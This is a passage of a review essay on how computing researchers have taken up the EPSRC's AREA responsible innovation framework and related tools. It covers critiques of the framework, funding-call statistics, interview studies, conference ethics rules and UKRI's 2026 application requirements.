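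This modest version is still useful when people disagree about values. People who disagree about surveillance, for example, can still benefit from knowing exactly what a system records. But the grid also includes questions about how to "ensure" that products are socially desirable, and a team needs some standard to answer them. ORBIT does supply one, advising researchers to check whether an innovation fits existing cultural norms and to respect values that it traces to the European Union's treaty, including security, privacy and social justice. Security and privacy often conflict, as they would if the police bought the emergency software. Existing norms would have counted against many changes that people later welcomed. Nulli and colleagues also go further than the article by presenting the grid as a way for researchers "to determine whether their work is done responsibly". Researchers can't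 determine that from a list of open questions unless someone judges the answers.

ORBIT offers some protection against sham engagement. It directs teams to ask who chose the stakeholders, and it sets out levels of engagement that run from consulting people, through involving and collaborating with them, to empowering them with a role in governance. But it doesn't specify which level a project needs. A company that has already decided what to do could run a survey, report that it had consulted the public, and proceed as planned. Genus and Stirling raise a related worry that public engagement in general tends to stay on the margins while the important commitments are made elsewhere.

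The framework is weakest in how it deals with power. Jirotka and colleagues conclude that acting responsibly is a shared effort, and that it is "less about accountability and liability" than about caring for the public and responding to it. This view has some merit, because when many people have contributed to a system, a search for the guilty party may fail. People who fear blame also tend to hide problems, as the researchers who worried about their grants did, and caring for the public can begin before anyone has established fault.

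But care depends on people being willing, and the people in the article's opening example may not be. A company that uses software to allocate work and set pay may profit from the features its workers object to. Jirotka and colleagues begin by asking how to ensure accountability in such cases, but their framework plays it down. Genus and Stirling similarly complain that the RRI literature as a whole makes relatively little direct provision for dealing with power.

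Jirotka and colleagues would probably answer that they want to spread responsibility across funders, professional bodies, universities and companies, so that researchers don't bear it alone. They also tell companies and researchers that RRI can be a source of creativity and new ideas. That is a good selling point when the responsible product is also the more successful one, as it might be with software that paramedics trust, but it gives a firm no reason to act responsibly if it would lose money by doing so.

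With such a firm, the framework needs backing from someone who can penalize it for not complying. Eden and colleagues' version of stage-gating has some of this backing, because the panel reports to a funder who can withhold money, but a funder's influence mostly ends with the grant. After that, the pressure has to come from customers, regulators or courts, which is how privacy became something companies couldn't ignore.

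## Have computing researchers taken it up?

Few computing researchers seem to have used AREA Plus. More of them encountered EPSRC's original AREA, mostly as optional guidance, and it later became the basis of a framework for AI.

### Citations and replies

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had recorded 142 citations of the 2017 article by May 2026. Many people therefore know of it, but some may have mentioned it only in passing, and the count doesn't show whether anyone worked through the sixteen cells. No computer scientist seems to have published a reply, for or against. This could mean that they had no objection or that they weren't interested.

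In *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020), David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, cites Jirotka and colleagues on methods of engagement but bases his own framework on EPSRC's AREA. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which Jirotka co-wrote, also introduces responsible innovation through AREA, alongside the EU's Rome Declaration. It defines responsible robotics as applying responsible innovation throughout a robot's life, from design and manufacture to repair and recycling.

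### CARE and Act

Leslie's framework, CARE and Act, is the clearest case of adapting AREA for computing. The name stands for considering context, anticipating impacts, reflecting on purposes, positionality (how researchers' own place in society affects what they notice) and power, engaging inclusively, and acting responsibly and transparently. *Don't "research fast and break things"* (2022), which applies the framework to computational social science, describes it as an extension of AREA to data science and AI.

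Leslie's main addition is the opening step. Leslie argues that a team can't anticipate impacts well until it understands the setting its system will enter, including the needs, expectations and obligations of people there. This is sensible advice for a team building software for a particular hospital. It is less useful to researchers developing general methods, who may have no setting to study. These were also the researchers who most often thought AREA's questions didn't concern them.

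CARE and Act also mentions power explicitly in one of its steps, while AREA Plus contains little about it. A team that reflects on power may notice that its customer and the people affected by its work want different things, but noticing this doesn't give the weaker side more influence.

The framework is still used as teaching material. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a workbook for AI project teams, tells them to return to the framework at each stage of a project so that using it becomes a habit, but it is unknown how many teams do so.

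Some AI researchers have also taken up the wider idea of RRI. *Position: We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research* (2025) proposes three stages for building RRI principles into applied work, the last of which ends with testing whether a system keeps working as intended. In one example, researchers developed benchmarks for aligning language models with public broadcasters' existing AI principles. The broadcasters already had a duty to keep human editors in charge, so the researchers didn't have to persuade them that responsibility mattered.

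Other people have turned AREA into packs of cards with prompts for discussion. According to *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024), a paper on trust in medical AI, the makers of one pack warn that using the cards doesn't mean a team has "done" responsible innovation. The paper also cites Portillo and colleagues, who studied how researchers use such tools, including ORBIT's self-assessment, and concluded that researchers need support and commitment from their institutions.

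### EPSRC's policy in its first years

The best figures on uptake are about EPSRC's policy rather than the article. Owen and colleagues searched the council's published funding calls from 2013 to 2017 for mentions of responsible innovation, RRI or AREA.

| Year | Share of calls mentioning it | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5% | 4 of 74 |
| 2014 | 9% | 7 of 79 |
| 2015 | 31% | 24 of 78 |
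| 2016 | 34% | 19 of 56 |
| 2017 (part of the year) | 33% | 4 of 12 |
| Whole period | 19% | 58 of 299 |

The jump in 2015 was less of an improvement than it looks, because EPSRC staff added a short paragraph about AREA that year to the standard text at the end of call documents. Of the 58 calls, 59% contained only a general pointer of this kind, with no request to applicants. In another 18%, EPSRC asked applicants to build responsible innovation activities into their proposals. Only two calls explicitly linked responsible innovation to how EPSRC would evaluate proposals. A member of staff explained that research quality always came first, and that the council was unlikely to bring in a social scientist to review such a small part of an application.

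Fewer than 1.5% of proposals each year mentioned responsible innovation. Researchers choose their own topic in standard proposals, and EPSRC received only eight of these that mentioned it between 2009 and early 2017. It funded two.

Quantum technology, doctoral training and synthetic biology received 81% of the grant money for projects with a responsible innovation element. Several other themes, including the digital economy, shared the rest. It is a little surprising that computing doesn't stand out in these figures either, because EPSRC's ICT theme had paid for both the interview study and ORBIT.

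Doctoral training gave EPSRC a chance to reach researchers before their habits had formed. In its 2013 call for Centres for Doctoral Training, which train groups of PhD students in a shared field, the council encouraged responsible innovation training but didn't require it. In December 2016, it reviewed the 115 centres it had funded and asked each one how it helped students reflect on wider ethical issues, giving responsible innovation training as an example. Only 3.5% of the centres, or about four, reported training specifically in line with AREA, though 60% reported some specific ethics training. Answers were limited to 100 words, so a few centres may have left out relevant training, though the example in the question should have prompted them to mention it.

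EPSRC was firmer in its 2018 call, which required every student to receive training in line with AREA and centres to show that they had set aside resources for it. The council funded 75 centres under this call in early 2019. Owen and colleagues finished their study too soon to find out what the students learned or whether the training affected their research.

### Why researchers resisted

Owen and colleagues also interviewed EPSRC staff and academics about the slow uptake. Some reasons they heard were familiar from computing: researchers appealed to academic freedom, assumed their work was already good for society, or said it was too far from any application. Others concerned the way universities work. Promotion and national research assessments reward publications and impact, so time spent on responsible innovation could hurt an early-career researcher. Government policy put economic growth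 first, and academics might resist anything that seemed to hinder it. Reviewers rarely questioned the social benefits that applicants promised.

Researchers who did respond often relabelled what they were already doing, such as research integrity, health and safety, or public talks, as responsible innovation. Owen and colleagues call this "domestication". Responsible innovation also depended on a few enthusiasts, and interviewees feared that it would fade if those people left. EPSRC itself had disbanded the advisory group that helped to create the policy.

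Much of this comes from academics familiar with responsible innovation, describing colleagues who weren't interested. Those colleagues might give different reasons. The explanation about careers is still persuasive because it fits the pattern in the proposals. Most mentions of responsible innovation were in themes where EPSRC required or strongly encouraged it, and there were almost none where applicants had nothing to gain by it.

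These data cover all of EPSRC's fields, from chemistry to engineering. Nearly all the data predate the May 2017 article, so they can't show whether it had any effect. Owen and Macnaghten designed the policy and had good reason to hope for better results, which makes the disappointing figures more believable. But designers of a framework may focus too much on whether researchers use its name. Owen and colleagues acknowledge that the counts would miss a team that discussed possible harms with outsiders without calling it responsible innovation.

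### What computing researchers have said since

Interviews avoid that problem, because researchers can describe what they do in their own words. For *"That's important, but..."* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, from PhD students to full professors. All did applied work that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Four said they spent no time on it.

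Eighteen participants had nevertheless seen their own research produce unintended consequences, and 13 described how this had affected later decisions. One group released a prototype language system expecting little interest, but the public sent it over a million hostile inputs. The researchers spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter. Another participant changed research topics after reading comments on Reddit.

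Several participants relied on their university's ethics board to catch such problems. American boards can't do this, because federal rules exclude a study's effects on society at large from their review. Others thought that good intentions made harm unlikely. Several knew colleagues who disregarded the social effects of their work, and one suggested that they might leave the matter to policymakers. Another participant had worked on computer vision that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

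These participants accepted the responsibility in principle, while many of the British researchers interviewed a decade earlier had at first resisted the whole subject. But both groups gave much the same reasons for not acting on that responsibility.

Do and colleagues identify two main barriers. Academics need to publish quickly, and they have no formal method for thinking about consequences. Participants asked for checklists, worked examples and advice on when to bring in outside experts. ORBIT had been offering roughly this kind of material for years. The interviews suggest that the British work hadn't spread far, though they aren't a test of AREA, because EPSRC's policy doesn't apply in North America. Do and colleagues review several methods for anticipating harm, such as value-sensitive design and design fiction, but don't name AREA.

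Companies are a harder setting, because research there can reach customers quickly. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers...*, interviewed 25 researchers at different companies. They found that four things affected whether researchers addressed the social impact of their work: their relationship with product teams, a culture that valued innovation and speed, misconceptions about what social impact is, and a lack of tools and support. Their history of efforts to get computing researchers to consider such impacts begins in 2018 and covers two reports from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, but doesn't mention AREA or the 2017 article.

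Deng and colleagues then tested their own tool on users, which Jirotka's team had not reported doing. They designed an impact assessment template with the 25 researchers and 16 people experienced in such assessments, and 15 research interns at a large American technology company tried it for a week. They report that the template had both strengths and limitations. A week-long trial with interns can show whether the template is usable, but not whether it would lead a senior researcher with a product deadline to change their plans.

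### Pressure from conferences

AI researchers have felt more pressure from conferences than from frameworks like AREA. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the possible effects of their work on society, good and bad. A year later it relaxed the rule and moved the question into a longer checklist. Conferences have power over academics, who need to publish, but they use it after the research is finished. A student told Do and colleagues that such statements make people think about consequences when writing, not when designing studies. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) calls statements and checklists inadequate and argues that machine learning researchers should have to defend the social claims they make for their work.

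Computer security researchers tried to slip vulnerabilities into Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether its developers would notice. They didn't ask for the developers' consent, and when they later consulted their ethics board, it decided that the study didn't involve human subjects. The study caused a scandal, the researchers withdrew their paper, and security conferences set up their own ethics committees.

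Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the four top computer security conferences in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers. The interviewees strongly wanted research to be ethical but didn't agree on values or on how to make decisions. In papers that discussed ethics, researchers mostly reported ethics board approval, the protection of participants, or how they had warned a company about a flaw. They seldom weighed harms against benefits. In the terms of AREA Plus, security researchers wrote about process but still said little about product or purpose.

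The field is still working on this. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a later interview study on ethics at security and privacy conferences, discusses mandatory ethics sections and suggests shared policies and teaching materials. The researchers have also started a public wiki on the subject. But people need time to use such guidance. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of people who work on responsible AI, one participant said the team could do fieldwork because it had the "luxury of time" at a research institute, which others lacked.

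### What British funders require in 2026

A funder can intervene earlier than a conference, before the work begins. EPSRC still recommends AREA to all its researchers without prescribing a method. UKRI now sets a firmer requirement in its common application form, where applicants must describe the ethical or RRI implications of the proposed work or explain why they think there are none. In May 2026, UKRI introduced a more structured set of questions on these implications and made them mandatory for research and fellowship funding.

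UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, updated in September 2026, says assessors look for applicants who identify the wider implications of their work, maximise its benefits, minimise unintended harm such as misuse, and manage all this throughout the project. The guidance doesn't mention AREA. The question covering these points also leaves out much of what made AREA distinctive, because it doesn't ask applicants to examine their motives or open their plans to public debate. In this respect it is closer to the risk register that EPSRC tried in 2009.

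The emphasis on misuse came from the life sciences. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* explains that, partly because of advances in AI, its biological and medical research councils had revised their policy on research that could be used to cause harm. It adds that a new question on the form would support the policy.

Even so, the form may ease one of the oldest problems, which is that computing researchers once feared they would lose a grant if they described possible harms. If every applicant has to discuss misuse, a frank answer stands out less, and an applicant who ignores the subject looks careless. Applicants can still choose a minor harm and a convenient remedy, so a lot depends on whether assessors know enough to object.

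Universities also encourage their researchers to use AREA. Imperial College London's *Responsible Research Innovation* tells applicants for its UKRI-funded impact projects to consider responsible innovation and points them to AREA. The University of Manchester promises to give researchers the tools to follow AREA and to "recognise and reward them for doing so". If Manchester does this in promotions, it will deal with the incentive that Owen and colleagues' interviewees complained about most.

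UKRI doesn't appear to have published its own RRI framework. EPSRC's equality, diversity and inclusion plan for 2026 to 2029 mentions a "UKRI framework for responsible research and innovation", in which the council intends to include guidance on making research results accessible to everyone. But UKRI's page on responsible innovation, updated in July 2026, lists only EPSRC's AREA and PAS 440, a guidance standard for companies. EPSRC may mean AREA, which Manchester calls by almost the same name, or a document that UKRI is still preparing.

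UKRI's first AI strategy mentions neither AREA nor RRI, although it is where computing researchers might most expect to find AREA. The strategy, which the OECD's *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026) dates to February 2026, directs more than £1.6 billion to the AI sector and has a foreword by Charlotte Deane, the head of EPSRC. One of its six priorities is "responsible and trustworthy AI", but it concentrates on safety, explainability, bias and assurance (evidence that a system works as it should), which mostly concern the product. UKRI does promise tools and training to help the AI projects it funds develop AI responsibly, "mandated where appropriate", but doesn't say which tools or when they would be compulsory.
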